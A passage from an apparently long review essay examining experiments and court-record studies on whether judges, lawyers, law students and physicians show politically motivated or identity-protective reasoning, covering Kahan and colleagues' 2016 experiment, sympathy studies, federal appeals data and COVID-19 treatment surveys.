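| Court judges | 1.12 | 0.40 |

Kahan and colleagues conclude that neither legal practice nor experience as a judge gives meaningful protection against identity-protective cognition outside legal work. The results for judges fit that conclusion well, since judges were nearly as divided as the public on environmental dangers and somewhat more divided on social deviance. The results for lawyers fit it less well. Lawyers were no less divided than the public on social deviance, but only about half as divided on environmental dangers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Lawyers therefore don't appear to be generally immune, but it is an exaggeration to say that they are just like everyone else outside legal work.

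A more serious problem is that the two halves of the study rest on different kinds of evidence. In the legal problems, the researchers randomly varied the parties' identities and checked whether the rulings changed. For the dangers, they only measured opinions and found that these correlated with worldview. Such a correlation can arise without any bias, as it did among Kahan's six imaginary partisans. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges resist the bias in legal work than that they show it elsewhere.

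Kahan and colleagues chose these dangers because earlier studies had connected the public's opinions about them to identity-protective cognition. They would probably say that the same pattern among judges has the same cause, but elsewhere in the article they insist that studies of the public cannot show how judges reason about law. They could answer that a judge thinking about nuclear waste is reasoning as a member of the public. That answer assumes that being a judge protects against identity-protective cognition only on legal questions, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to test. A proper test would give judges non-legal evidence and randomly vary which side it supported, as the geoengineering experiment did with the public.

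### From judges to climate scientists

Some critics of climate science argue that scientists' political loyalties have distorted their findings. If so, agreement among scientists would be a poorer guide to the facts, because it is worth trusting only if scientists would change their minds in response to contrary evidence. Kahan and colleagues think their results are a reason to give this criticism less weight, even though their experiment included no scientists.

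Kahan and colleagues' argument depends on the theory behind the experiment, which Margolis had used to explain why experts and the public disagree about environmental dangers. The theory predicted that lawyers and judges would resist identity-protective cognition in their own work, and they did. It also predicts that climate scientists will resist it when they study the climate. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that a direct study of scientists would be stronger evidence, but add that "discount does not mean dismiss."

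The meaning of "debris" in a littering law is not a political question, and politics entered the judges' problem only through the parties to the case. Over a career, a judge applies the same rule to all kinds of people, so favoritism can show up as inconsistency. A climate scientist, by contrast, works on a question whose answer is itself politically charged, and a given answer favors the same side in every study. Any bias would be harder for the scientist to notice, and a whole field could come to share it.

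Kahan raised a similar possibility in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?* while the article was in press. He suggested that experts might agree on a claim because accepting it has become a mark of competence in their field, whether or not it is true. He pointed to a 1993 experiment by Jonathan Koehler, in which scientists who had publicly taken sides on parapsychology judged a study's methods partly by whether its result supported their side. Kahan concluded that there were "only competing plausible conjectures" about scientists until someone tested them the same way as the judges.

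The climate scientist Judith Curry, whom the 2016 article cites as one of the critics, welcomed the idea. Curry (2015) called for experiments on climate scientists with a range of views, run by social scientists who have no stake in the climate debate. She also wanted to know why scientists and professional societies far outside climate science support the climate consensus. Under the theory, they have no special protection from bias on that subject, so the argument from the judges' results does not apply to their support.

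Kahan and colleagues also think the public's readiness to see bias in fair rulings is a problem for the courts. Written opinions are supposed to reassure people, but those without legal training may be unable to tell a good legal reason from a partisan excuse. They therefore want researchers to test ways to show the public that rulings are neutral, as others test ways to communicate science.

### Volunteers, low stakes and missing courts

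The judges were volunteers. *Judge AI* (2026) notes that real judges rarely agree to be studied, and those who do may take more pride than others in being impartial. The researchers recruited at some unusual conferences, including a meeting of chief judges of state appeals courts and a seminar on forensic science. The invitation said the study would examine legal reasoning in judges, lawyers, students and the public, so a judge who then read about a border fence might have guessed the purpose and taken extra care. That could even explain why the judges leaned slightly against their own side.

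Kahan and colleagues could reply that each judge saw only one version of a problem and so had nothing to compare it to, and that the same judges showed no sign of hiding their worldviews when they rated climate change. These points make deliberate concealment less likely, but they don't show that judges who ignored the invitation would have done as well.

Nothing depended on the rulings, either. Kahan and colleagues acknowledged in the instructions that a real judge would do more research and hear arguments from the parties. A judge who rules on immigration or abortion in a real case can also lose the goodwill of friends and allies. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of research on judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) concluded that judges overreact to the prospect of appeal, reappointment and promotion. Kahan and colleagues can point out that the public faced no consequences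 and still shifted by 22 points, so the problems could provoke the bias even when nothing was at stake. Real courts also have the steadying factors that Llewellyn listed. It is therefore unclear whether judges are more or less biased at work than they were in the experiment.

The shortened worldview questionnaire is a smaller concern. A rough measure can miss a real effect, but the same four questions detected a large identity effect among the public and predicted the judges' own views of environmental dangers. Questions too crude to detect bias in judges would probably have missed these relationships too.

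Everyone in the experiment played a judge, but lawyers normally represent one side. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) cites several studies in which people in legal roles found evidence more credible when it suited their side of the case. The 2016 experiment suggests that lawyers can set aside their cultural loyalties when asked to be neutral, but it did not test whether they can do the same with a client's interests.

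Evans acknowledged two further limits. The experiment included no constitutional question, and such questions may leave more room for judges' differing theories of how legal institutions should work. It also tested only state judges, and some people consider the US Supreme Court more political than other courts. A constitutional version would be difficult to design because it would need a rule that clearly makes the parties' cause irrelevant, as the rule in the protest experiment did.

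Federal judges pose no such difficulty, but the best-known experiments on them have tested other things. In one, described in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave federal judges a car-accident case with no political content and varied which party was more sympathetic.

The litigants' politics were also a side issue in both problems. Rachlinski and Wistrich found that judges' personal characteristics matter most when a case is directly about those characteristics. For example, a judge's party affiliation predicts votes in voting-rights cases. Kahan and colleagues would answer that such cases often require judges to draw on values intrinsic to the law, so a partisan split need not be bias. Both can be right, because the experiment tested whether judges favor litigants whose politics they like, while votes in voting-rights cases also reflect disagreements about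 what the law should protect.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with new judges or published a critique devoted to it. The closest independent evidence comes from *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking* (2017), in which Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie gave hypothetical cases to more than 2,200 judges in 25 experiments. They found that the judges' political ideology mattered, "but only very little".

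## Other experiments on court judges and people with legal training

A single experiment with two legal problems could have produced an unusual result by chance. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie ran 25 experiments on judges, covering bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases. They found that a judge's political ideology either made no difference or had an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and concluded that judges are not "politicians in robes".

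The standard deviation here measures how much rulings vary from judge to judge. For a yes-or-no ruling, it equals √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of judges who rule yes. If judges split evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and a quarter of that is 12.5 points. If 90% rule the same way, the standard deviation is 30 points, and a quarter of that is 7.5 points. If the effect is read as the gap between the parties, then in an evenly split case about 56% of one party's judges and 44% of the other's would rule for the same litigant.

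That gap is large enough to matter to a litigant. If it reversed whenever the litigants' politics were swapped, it would be an identity effect of about 12 points, more than half the 22-point effect among the public in the 2016 experiment. But a party gap in one version of a case shows only polarization, and part of it may come from values intrinsic to law. For example, a judge who sets punitive damages has to decide how much punishment a wrong deserves.

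Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie describe their usual method in *Heart Versus Head* (2015). They speak at education programs for judges, under a vague title such as "judicial decision making", and hand out a few short hypothetical cases before the talk. The judges answer anonymously and usually state their political affiliation. Nearly everyone in the room takes part, so there is less reason than with the 2016 sample to worry that only judges proud of their impartiality volunteered. However, party affiliation is a cruder measure than cultural worldview and could miss divisions that cut across the parties.

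The team has found an effect of party among bankruptcy judges, though not consistently. In a 2006 study, judges' party influenced how willing they were to discharge, or cancel, debt. The researchers later gave a different case to 201 bankruptcy judges, more than half of those then in office, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

### Sympathetic and unsympathetic litigants

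That later case was one of six in *Heart Versus Head*, which tested whether feelings about litigants affect judges' rulings. About 1,800 American and Canadian judges took part, and each judge saw only one version of a case. The table gives the share of judges who made each ruling, except in the last row, which gives the median award.

| Case | Ruling | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
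|---|---|---|---|
| Forged visa | The act was forgery | Father of a sick child: 44% | Drug cartel's hired killer: 60% |
| Medical marijuana | Charge dismissed | Accountant with bone cancer: 84% | Unemployed man on probation: 54% |
| Jail strip search | Search policy unconstitutional | Student protester: 84% | Armed robber: 50% |
| Credit card debt | Debt discharged | Trip to a sick mother: 52% | Spring break trip: 32% |
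| Workplace drug test | Evidence admitted | Marijuana user: 44% | Heroin user: 55% |
| Polluted lake | Punitive damages | In-state polluter: $1 million | Out-of-state polluter: $1.5 million |

The drug-test difference was only marginally significant, but the others were unlikely to be due to chance. Where the researchers had data on the judges' political party, it made no significant difference to how the judges ruled or responded to the change of litigant.

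The forged-visa case is the most useful test of political bias, because illegal immigration divides the parties. The defendant had pasted a fake American visa into his genuine Peruvian passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. They split almost evenly, so the lack of a party gap can't be due to nearly all of them accepting the same legal answer, as it might be in the 2016 Disclosure problem. About 490 judges ruled, and roughly two-thirds of the sample were Democrats. With a sample like this, chance could move the gap between the parties by about 9 percentage points either way. The experiment would probably have detected a 12-point gap but could easily have missed a 5-point one.

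Even so, the experiment did not vary the defendant's politics. Kahan and colleagues point out that the experimenters designed the cases to arouse sympathies that most judges share, and had no reason to expect judges with opposed ideologies to react in opposite ways. In both versions of the visa case, the defendant was an illegal immigrant. He was a hired killer in one and the father of a sick child in the other, a difference that does not divide people by party.

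The team even removed a political detail from one experiment. An early version of the strip-search case compared an armed robber with a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. Among 53 appellate judges, slightly fewer sided with the nun than with the robber, a difference easily explained by chance. The researchers worried that the politics of antiwar protests might be affecting the answers, so in the main version they replaced the nun with a student protesting against higher tuition. The change was sensible for a test of sympathy, but a test of identity-protective cognition needs that kind of political detail.

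### Did the judges bend the law?

Kahan and colleagues also doubt that all of these judges were bending the law. The marijuana statute protected patients with a "serious or debilitating" condition. The accountant's doctor described his cancer as debilitating, while the younger man's doctor described mild seizures that were not debilitating. A judge could therefore have dismissed one charge and upheld the other simply by applying the statute. In the credit card case, the judges had to decide whether the debtor had meant to cheat the bank. A debtor who borrowed to buy medicine for her mother may be more believable when she denies this than one who borrowed to buy drinks for her friends.

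Wistrich and colleagues accept that the credit card case is open to this criticism but reject it for the others. They argue that the question in the marijuana case was whether a doctor's affidavit is valid if the defendant got it after his arrest, and that the answer cannot depend on how ill he is. Kahan and colleagues have the better argument. Wistrich and colleagues meant to ask about the affidavit, but the judges ruled on whether to dismiss the charge, and a mild illness gave them a lawful reason to refuse.

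Their objection does not apply to the forged visa case, because a daughter's need for a liver transplant has no bearing on whether a visa is an identification document. It also does not apply to the strip search case, because the plaintiff claimed that the jail's policy of searching every new inmate was unconstitutional for everyone, so the plaintiff's identity should not have mattered. When other judges read that the same plaintiff was suing on behalf of a class of inmates, the gap between the student and the robber fell from 34 points to 14. The reminder seems to have made them think about people other than the student, although the drop was only marginally significant.

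These two results are a problem for the theory of situation sense, because legally irrelevant facts changed the rulings. Its defenders could reply that the cases were close, and that judges turned to sympathy only because they could not find an answer through their training. Wistrich and colleagues would largely agree, since they think judges follow the law when it is clear. But if legal training protects judges from bias only when the law is clear, the protection is weakest in the disputes where impartiality matters most.

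Experienced judges were no less swayed by sympathy in the forged visa case than new ones. Newly appointed or elected judges were 13 points harsher on the killer than on the father, and experienced judges were 16 points harsher. The evidence on specialists is mixed. Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, but there were only 36 of them. The bankruptcy judges, who were also specialists, gave rulings that differed by 20 points. None of the six experiments included members of the public, so they cannot show whether judges resist sympathy better than other people do.

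In the pollution case, the irrelevant detail was group membership. State judges in Minnesota, New Jersey and Ohio had to set punitive damages against a manufacturer that had secretly dumped toxic chemicals in a lake and poisoned a swimmer. They tended to award more when a polluter from another state had harmed a resident of their own. The effect was clearest in Minnesota, where only the outsider had crossed a state line to commit the offense, which some judges may have thought made it worse. In the other two states, the polluter crossed the line in both versions. The median award was higher for the outsider in New Jersey and the same for both polluters in Ohio.

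This experiment came the closest of the six to testing group loyalty, and it suggests that such loyalty can influence judges. But sharing a state with a polluter is a much weaker bond than sharing a political or religious outlook, and the judges' standing among friends and colleagues hardly depended on the award.

### Research on the death penalty

An older experiment used a subject on which judges do have strong political commitments. In 1999, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci gave state court judges and law students summaries of two US Supreme Court cases on the death penalty, along with social science research the Court had discussed. They varied whether the research supported the death penalty. Participants rated how relevant the research was to the case, whether a court should admit it as evidence, and whether it should be decisive.

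In one of the two cases, where the Court was using research to make new law of general application, participants rated research higher when it matched their own view of the death penalty. Kahan and colleagues report that the students' views affected their ratings of both admissibility and decisiveness, while the judges' views affected only decisiveness.

The explanation of this split that Kahan and colleagues favor is that professional judgment protected the judges where legal training gave them a standard to apply. Courts have rules about admitting evidence that judges regularly apply. Whether research should decide if the death penalty is constitutional is a broader question, and the answer depends partly on values intrinsic to law. A judge who believes that execution is cruel whatever it achieves can consistently treat a study that finds no deterrent effect as another sufficient reason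 to strike down the penalty, and a study that finds such an effect as irrelevant. A judge who thinks murderers deserve to die can do the reverse. Both would look biased in the data, even though each had applied a single principle throughout.

A less favorable interpretation is that the judges resisted bias only when the outcome was not at stake. Admitting a study does not commit a judge to an outcome, but calling it decisive may force her to accept one she dislikes. Wistrich and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of motivated reasoning in judges.

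The experiment can't separate these readings, because the judges were asked about constitutionality without a rule that made their moral views irrelevant. The results also may not be evidence about political identity. Kahan and colleagues describe the judges' political outlooks as one of the influences on their ratings, but Redding and Reppucci reported no relationship between political views and the ratings. They found that the ratings depended on whether the research agreed with a participant's opinion of the death penalty, and ordinary confirmation bias could produce that pattern.

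### Precedents and thinking "like a judge"

Experiments on law students give a less favorable picture of legal training than experiments on judges do. In *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, Braman and Nelson (2007) studied how people decide whether an earlier case is similar enough to serve as a precedent. They proposed that political attitudes affect rulings by changing how similar the cases seem, and that this bias should be greatest when the cases are moderately alike, because nearly identical or wholly different cases leave little room for interpretation.

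In two experiments, one on undergraduates and the other on undergraduates and law students, participants read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination dispute in which someone cited an earlier case as precedent. Participants were more likely to see the earlier case as similar to the new dispute if its outcome supported the policy they favored there, and legal training did not appear to reduce this tendency. *Flexible Legal Similarity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, inferred that real judges also see as much similarity as they need to reach the outcome they want.

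That inference goes too far. Law students have handled few real disputes, so they have had little chance to develop situation sense. Kahan and colleagues add that the dispute involved a conflict between antidiscrimination laws and free speech, so participants may have relied on values intrinsic to law when they compared the cases. Still, the result counts against the idea that law school by itself teaches neutrality, and it is compatible with the law students' inconclusive results in the 2016 experiment.

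Pryor (2016), in *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, asked whether the role of judge can itself make people more neutral. In three experiments, lay people and law students had to think about a political controversy either "like a judge" or from a neutral or political point of view. Those in the judge's role relied less on their own preferences. Even a little legal training made participants more responsive to the role and better at recognizing strong legal arguments.

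Pryor suggests that people want to defend their beliefs but also to see themselves as fair. Accepting an argument against their own side normally hurts their self-esteem, and taking the role of a judge makes up for this by letting them take pride in being even-handed. If so, the role gives people another identity to live up to. A simpler explanation is that participants gave the answer they thought a judge would give, without assessing the arguments any differently.

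In either case, the role alone does not remove the bias. Everyone in the 2016 experiment had to rule as a judge would, and the public still showed a large identity effect. In a further experiment by Pryor, an emotionally negative and legally irrelevant image influenced people who were thinking like judges as much as it influenced the others. Similarly, in *Heart Versus Head*, political party made little difference but sympathy made a large one.

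### Lawyers who argue for one side

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested how quickly representing one side affects a lawyer's assessment of a case. In groups of three, 391 students at two leading American law schools held a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. One student represented the government, another represented the defendant, and the third acted as a justice. Each student then predicted which side would win in the real Court.

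Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The mock justices fell in between, at 40%. In most semesters, the students had received their roles and materials less than an hour earlier. The gap was about the same size among those who had received their roles five days in advance.

The students were assigned sides at random, so their politics cannot explain the gap. The 30-point gap is close to the public's identity effect in the Littering problem, although the students were making predictions and the public was making rulings. A lawyer could therefore be free of identity-protective cognition and still badly misjudge a client's chances. In practice, the two biases are likely to overlap, because lawyers have some choice of clients. When a lawyer who cares about the environment overrates an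 environmental group's case, it may be impossible to tell which bias is responsible.

Spamann avoids calling this effect motivated reasoning. Similar biases persist after people give up a role and no longer have any reason to favor its side, which suggests that preparing a one-sided argument changes how strong the evidence looks. If that is right, a lawyer cannot remove the bias just by deciding to be fair.

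Before making their predictions, some students in the experiment saw a reminder that they should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among these students and 31 points among those who had argued under similar conditions but saw no reminder. The margin of error for the reminded group was also 26 points, so the reminder might have helped somewhat without the experiment detecting it. Spamann cites another experiment, on people without legal training, in which writing down the weaknesses of their own case eliminated the bias.

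The order of events may explain why the judge's role helped in Pryor's experiments while Spamann's reminder had no clear effect. Pryor's participants approached the controversy as judges, while Spamann's students had already argued for one side.

### Resistance to politics in particular

Together with the 2016 experiment, the larger studies make it unlikely that party loyalty strongly affects how judges decide ordinary hypothetical cases. They add much less evidence about cases in which a ruling would help or harm a judge's own political group, because almost none of them varied this factor. They also don't show how often bias changes real rulings. Rachlinski and Wistrich found no study with a usable estimate, and caution that researchers' interest in judges' failings probably makes judges look worse than they are.

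The contrast between politics and sympathy suggests another explanation besides situation sense, which is vigilance. Judges may resist political influence because they know that people will accuse them of it, while sympathy for a desperate father does not feel like a bias to guard against. Situation sense predicts that training weakens the influence of every legally irrelevant fact, whereas vigilance would work only against influences that judges have learned to suspect. The visa and strip-search results fit vigilance better. A direct test would use a case that divides judges evenly and vary the litigant's politics and hardships separately. If vigilance is the explanation, only the hardships should change the rulings.

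## What court records show

Court records show how judges rule in real cases, where someone may be deported or fined. Most research on these records concerns the American federal courts, where presidents appoint judges for life. A single trial judge usually decides a case first, and the losing side can appeal to a circuit court, where a panel of three judges reviews the ruling. Researchers classify judges by the party of the president who appointed them, so "Democratic judge" here means one appointed by a Democratic president.

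### Party differences in ordinary appeals

Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, examined about 640,000 circuit court decisions from 1985 to 2020. The panel's party makeup was associated with the outcome in types of cases that make up about 90% of the total. Earlier studies had mostly used a few thousand published opinions on subjects such as abortion and affirmative action, where a party difference is less surprising.

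Most of the cases were between parties of unequal power, such as a prisoner and a prison. The more Democratic judges a panel had, the more often it sided with the weaker party, a pattern Cohen calls "pro-weak". If the weaker party had appealed, a pro-weak decision was one that overturned at least part of the ruling or sent it back. If the stronger party had appealed, it was one that left the ruling alone. The regression results in Cohen (2024), the discussion-paper version of the article, imply these rates of pro-weak decisions:

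| Type of case | Three Republican judges | Three Democratic judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant against the government | 7% | 19% | 12 points |
| Individual against an institution | 23% | 33% | 10 points |
| Criminal appeals | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| All six types studied | 13% | 20% | 7 points |

Another 80,000 or so cases were civil suits between two individuals or two institutions, with no obvious weaker party. In these cases, panels with more Democratic judges were more likely to overturn the trial judge, a pattern Cohen calls "less-deference". She suggests Democratic judges may care more about correcting every mistake, and Republican judges more about the time and money saved by leaving rulings alone.

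Weaker parties bring most appeals, so a general willingness to overturn rulings could look like sympathy for the weak. Cohen checked this by looking at appeals from the stronger party. In criminal cases and in suits between individuals and institutions, Democratic panels overturned these rulings less often than Republican panels, so a greater willingness to overturn rulings cannot be the whole explanation. When the federal government appealed in a civil suit, the panel's makeup made no clear difference.

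Circuit courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so Democratic panels do not get stronger claims from immigrants or prisoners. The differences therefore almost certainly come from the judges. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, two former chief judges of a circuit court, had argued that politics rarely matters at this level, and Edwards pointed out that panels nearly always agree. About 97% of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous, but the party differences appeared among those too, since three Republican judges can all agree to reject an appeal that three Democratic judges would all have granted.

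The overall difference of 7 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation, no larger than the quarter of a standard deviation that Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie sometimes found in hypothetical cases. Even so, Cohen estimates that if Al Gore had won the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections and filled the judicial vacancies that George W. Bush filled, about 10,000 appeals over the next twenty years would have ended differently.

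These patterns are not by themselves evidence of identity-protective cognition, because a judge who reads immigration law generously, or thinks appeals courts should correct more errors, would produce them without caring about any litigant's politics. Such views are values intrinsic to law. A test for an identity effect has to check whether rulings change with a detail that has no legal bearing.

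### When the panel and the trial judge share a party

The party of the trial judge is such a detail, because it has no bearing on whether the ruling was correct. Cohen and Dehejia (2024), in *Judges Judging Judges*, used about 400,000 appeals from the same years to see whether panels are more lenient toward trial judges from their own party. In the March 2026 revision of the paper, they find no clear sign of this before 2000 but a small effect afterward. Their estimates for published decisions after 2000 imply that panels overturned the following shares of rulings:

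| Panel | Republican trial judge | Democratic trial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican judges | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Three Democratic judges | 47.5% | 46.0% |

Democratic and Republican panels were each slightly more lenient toward trial judges from their own party. This advantage averaged a little under 1.5 points, compared with an identity effect of 22 points among the public in the 2016 experiment. The difference between the panels was much larger, with Democratic panels 6 to 9 points more likely than Republican panels to overturn a ruling, depending on the trial judge's party.

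Panels publish the opinions they want to serve as precedents, so politics could affect which reversals they publish. Cohen and Dehejia's figures come from a model that treats reversing and publishing as a joint decision. A simpler analysis of published cases alone puts the advantage at about 3.5 points for each kind of panel. The 2016 experiment would probably not have detected even an effect of that size.

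The trial judge's party has no legal bearing on an appeal, but it helps predict how the judge ruled. Suppose employees win 60% of discrimination suits before Democratic trial judges and 40% before Republican ones, and the losing side always appeals. If a panel of three Democratic judges overturns 10% of rulings for employees and 20% of rulings against them, it will overturn 14% of the Democratic trial judges' rulings (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%) and 16% of the Republican trial judges' rulings (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%). This 2-point gap in favor of the panel's own party would appear even if the panel didn't know who the trial judges were.

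Cohen and Dehejia think differences in judicial philosophy like these explain more of the effect than party loyalty does. Their main evidence is that the effect is concentrated in cases on ideological subjects, such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. In those cases, an all-Democratic panel was about 8 percentage points more likely than an all-Republican panel to overturn a Republican trial judge, but only 4 points more likely to overturn a Democratic judge. In other cases the figures were 4 and 3 points, a difference that chance could explain.

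This evidence is weaker than it looks, because identity-protective cognition should also be strongest in cases that political groups care about. It does make simple favoritism toward fellow party members less likely, since that should appear in other cases as well. The effect after 2000 also appeared among appeals judges appointed before 2000, so the arrival of more partisan appeals judges cannot fully explain it. The paper acknowledges that trial judges' rulings may have become more partisan over the same period, which it cannot rule out. An experiment could settle the matter by giving appeals judges the same ruling and randomly varying which president had appointed its author.

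### Which disputes reach a judge

Kahan and colleagues consider the lack of experiments one of the two main weaknesses of earlier research on bias in judges. Experiments matter partly because court records include only the disputes that people chose to litigate. In 1984, the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein showed that this selection can hide differences between judges, a problem now known as the Priest-Klein effect.

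Suppose the strength of employees' claims against their employers is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Democratic judges rule for the employee if the claim is stronger than 50, and Republican judges if it is stronger than 70. If every dispute went to trial, employees would win 50% of the time before Democratic judges and 30% before Republican ones. But suppose both sides know who their judge is and settle any case more than 10 points from that judge's threshold. Democratic judges would then try only claims between 40 and 60, and Republican judges only claims between 60 and 80. Employees would win half of the trials before each group, so the trial records would not show the 20-point difference.

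Differences in which cases go to trial can also make identical judges look different. For example, two judges in different courts might both rule for the employee whenever a claim's strength is above 50. If overconfident employees in one court take every claim between 30 and 60 to trial, they will win a third of their cases, while employees in the other court win half.

Appeals mostly avoid this problem, because the losing side has to decide whether to appeal before it knows who will be on the panel. Democratic and Republican panels in the same circuit therefore get their cases from the same pool, so the usual form of the objection doesn't apply to Cohen's study or to Cohen and Dehejia's. Both studies also include unpublished decisions, which make up the majority of appeals but are missing from most earlier studies.

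Random assignment does not guarantee that the difference would be the same size in disputes that never reached a panel. In the example, parties who cannot predict their judges might fight over every claim between 40 and 80. Democratic judges would then side with the employee 75% of the time and Republican judges 25%, a gap of 50 points instead of the 20 across all disputes. Real appeals are often much more one-sided, which makes the gap smaller. Panels left the trial judge's ruling fully in place in about 82% of Cohen and Dehejia's cases.

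### What counts as a liberal ruling

Many studies label rulings as liberal or conservative, usually by a fixed rule. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, 2026) uses a standard scheme that counts any vote for a criminal defendant as liberal. By this measure, the gap in conservative rulings between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels grew from about 5 points in 1970 to about 20 points in 2025.

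The label cannot distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic values. A judge who thinks the Constitution strictly limits police searches and a judge who favors left-wing defendants will both cast many "liberal" votes. The scheme can also hide bias. If a Republican judge bent the law to help someone convicted of storming the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the vote would count as liberal and make the judge look less partisan.

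Cohen's pro-weak measure avoids the words "liberal" and "conservative" but has a similar problem, because a judge may have legal reasons for protecting weaker parties. Cohen and Dehejia's comparison is better because they count only whether the panel changed the ruling. They then compare the panel's treatment of Democratic and Republican trial judges, which removes the effect of its general willingness to change rulings but not the effect of differences in the content of the trial judges' rulings.

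A more direct test is whether the party gap reverses when the litigants' group changes. *Are Trump Judges Different?* (Klerman, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Choi, Gulati and Posner of religious freedom appeals. Judges appointed by Donald Trump voted for Christian or Jewish claimants 54% of the time, compared with 31% for Democratic judges. For Muslim claimants, the figures were 17% for Trump appointees and 44% for Democratic judges. A judge's broad or narrow view of religious freedom cannot by itself explain this reversal, since it should affect every religion in the same way.

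Trump's appointees were 37 points less favorable to Muslims than to Christians and Jews, while Democratic judges were 13 points more favorable to Muslims. These gaps average 25 points, about as large as the public's identity effect in the 2016 experiment. But nobody randomly assigned a religion to otherwise identical claims. If more of the Muslim claimants were prisoners, for example, judges' disagreements about prisoners' rights could produce the same reversal. This result is the strongest sign of an identity effect in these records, but confirming it would require comparing claims that differ only in religion.

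By contrast, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler cite a 2026 study by Boldt and colleagues that found no partisan differences among judges in the January 6 prosecutions. Klerman cites an unpublished paper that found no evidence that Trump's appointees gave these defendants different sentences. The defendants' politics were very obvious, but trial judges sentence people all the time, so the result is what situation sense would predict. These studies could still have missed a small effect.

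### Why the records and the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. The 2016 experiment tested for favoritism toward litigants, while most studies of court records test whether Democratic and Republican judges rule differently on similar cases. Judges can disagree with their colleagues and still treat both sides' litigants alike. In the large datasets, the closest thing to an identity effect is the advantage of about 1.5 points that Cohen and Dehejia found. The 2016 experiment could not rule out an effect that small, so the two results are compatible.

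Differences in judicial philosophy are probably the main reason for the broad party gap. They would explain why the gap appears even in civil suits with no political content, where Democratic judges defer less to the trial court. But almost any party gap can be attributed to philosophy after the fact, and judges may have adopted their philosophy because their political friends hold it. The explanation is most convincing when judges follow their philosophy to results their own side dislikes, and the religious freedom cases cast doubt on whether they always do.

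Such differences are likely among federal judges because presidents tend to choose judges who share their views, which makes the appointing party a good guide to a judge's philosophy. A larger gap than the one among state judges in the 2016 experiment could therefore come from this selection rather than from a greater tendency among federal judges to favor their own side's litigants.

A judge's party also seems to matter more in harder cases. Cohen's figures imply that replacing three Republican judges with three Democratic ones raised the rate of pro-weak decisions by about 13 percentage points in published cases, but only 5 in unpublished ones. Published cases more often raise new or disputed legal questions, so this supports the suspicion that the 2016 problems, on which most judges agreed, were too easy to reveal much disagreement. However, the 5-point gap in unpublished cases shows that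 judges of different parties diverge even when the law is fairly settled.

Real rulings can also affect a judge's career. Klerman examined lower-court votes in 2025 on challenges to the Trump administration's immigration policies. Trump's appointees supported the government in 58% of their votes, compared with 29% for other Republican judges and 21% for Democratic ones. The difference came almost entirely from Trump appointees aged 55 or younger, who supported the government in 8 of 10 votes, while older ones did so in 3 of 9. Klerman thinks the younger judges may be hoping for promotion to a higher court. That would be motivated reasoning or deliberate calculation for a personal goal rather than a group one. But 19 votes by Trump appointees are too few to establish much, and Choi, Gulati and Posner found no such age difference in religious freedom cases.

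The effect of deciding in a group is harder to judge. Cohen's results imply that replacing one Republican judge on an all-Republican panel with a Democrat raises the rate of pro-weak decisions by about 1 percentage point. Replacing a second adds about 2 points, and replacing the third adds 3 or 4. A lone Republican thus seems to restrain two Democratic colleagues more than a lone Democrat restrains two Republicans. Judges in the experiments answered alone, without colleagues who could restrain or encourage them.

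Panel decisions can also hide disagreement. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler found that panels with Trump appointees were no more likely to reach conservative outcomes than panels with other Republican judges. But when sitting with two Democratic judges, Trump appointees wrote dissents in about 8% of cases, while other Republican judges did so in 3%. Mixed panels may therefore make judges look more alike than they are, which would make the difference between the experiments and the records harder to explain.

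Most of the court data predate the experiments, so rising polarization since then can explain little of the conflict between the two. The effect Cohen and Dehejia found emerged around 2000, well before the 2016 article. Cohen's earlier working paper, *The Pervasive Influence of Ideology at the Federal Circuit Courts*, also found a stronger party pattern in published cases in the last two decades of its data. The gap Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler measured between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels has grown by about 3 points per decade since 1970. If that growth reflects more bias as well as more disagreement about law, judges might do somewhat worse on the 2016 problems today. Giving those problems to federal appeals judges would show whether the reassuring result extends to the courts where the party gap is best documented.

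## Physicians and policy staff weighing politically charged evidence

Judges can reasonably disagree about what a law is for. Whether a drug works is a question of fact, so a political split among physicians over a drug is harder to explain by professional values. Physicians in the United States split this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when prominent Republicans and conservative broadcasters promoted two unproven treatments, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and the antiparasitic drug ivermectin.

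Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 592 critical care physicians and 900 laypeople for *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*. They chose critical care because patients' wishes affect treatment less there than in other fields, so the answers should mostly reflect the physicians' own judgment. They surveyed the physicians in three rounds between April 2020 and April 2022, and the laypeople during the last round. After preplanned exclusions, they analyzed 410 responses from physicians and 882 from laypeople.

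### Beliefs about COVID-19 treatments

The physicians read about a hypothetical patient with severe COVID-19, chose treatments, and rated how well each one worked and how good the evidence for it was. The laypeople reported their beliefs about the treatments but didn't choose any. Both groups also answered questions about vaccines and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Ideology predicted eight of the ten physician outcomes and all six lay outcomes after the researchers controlled for age, gender and how Republican the person's county was.

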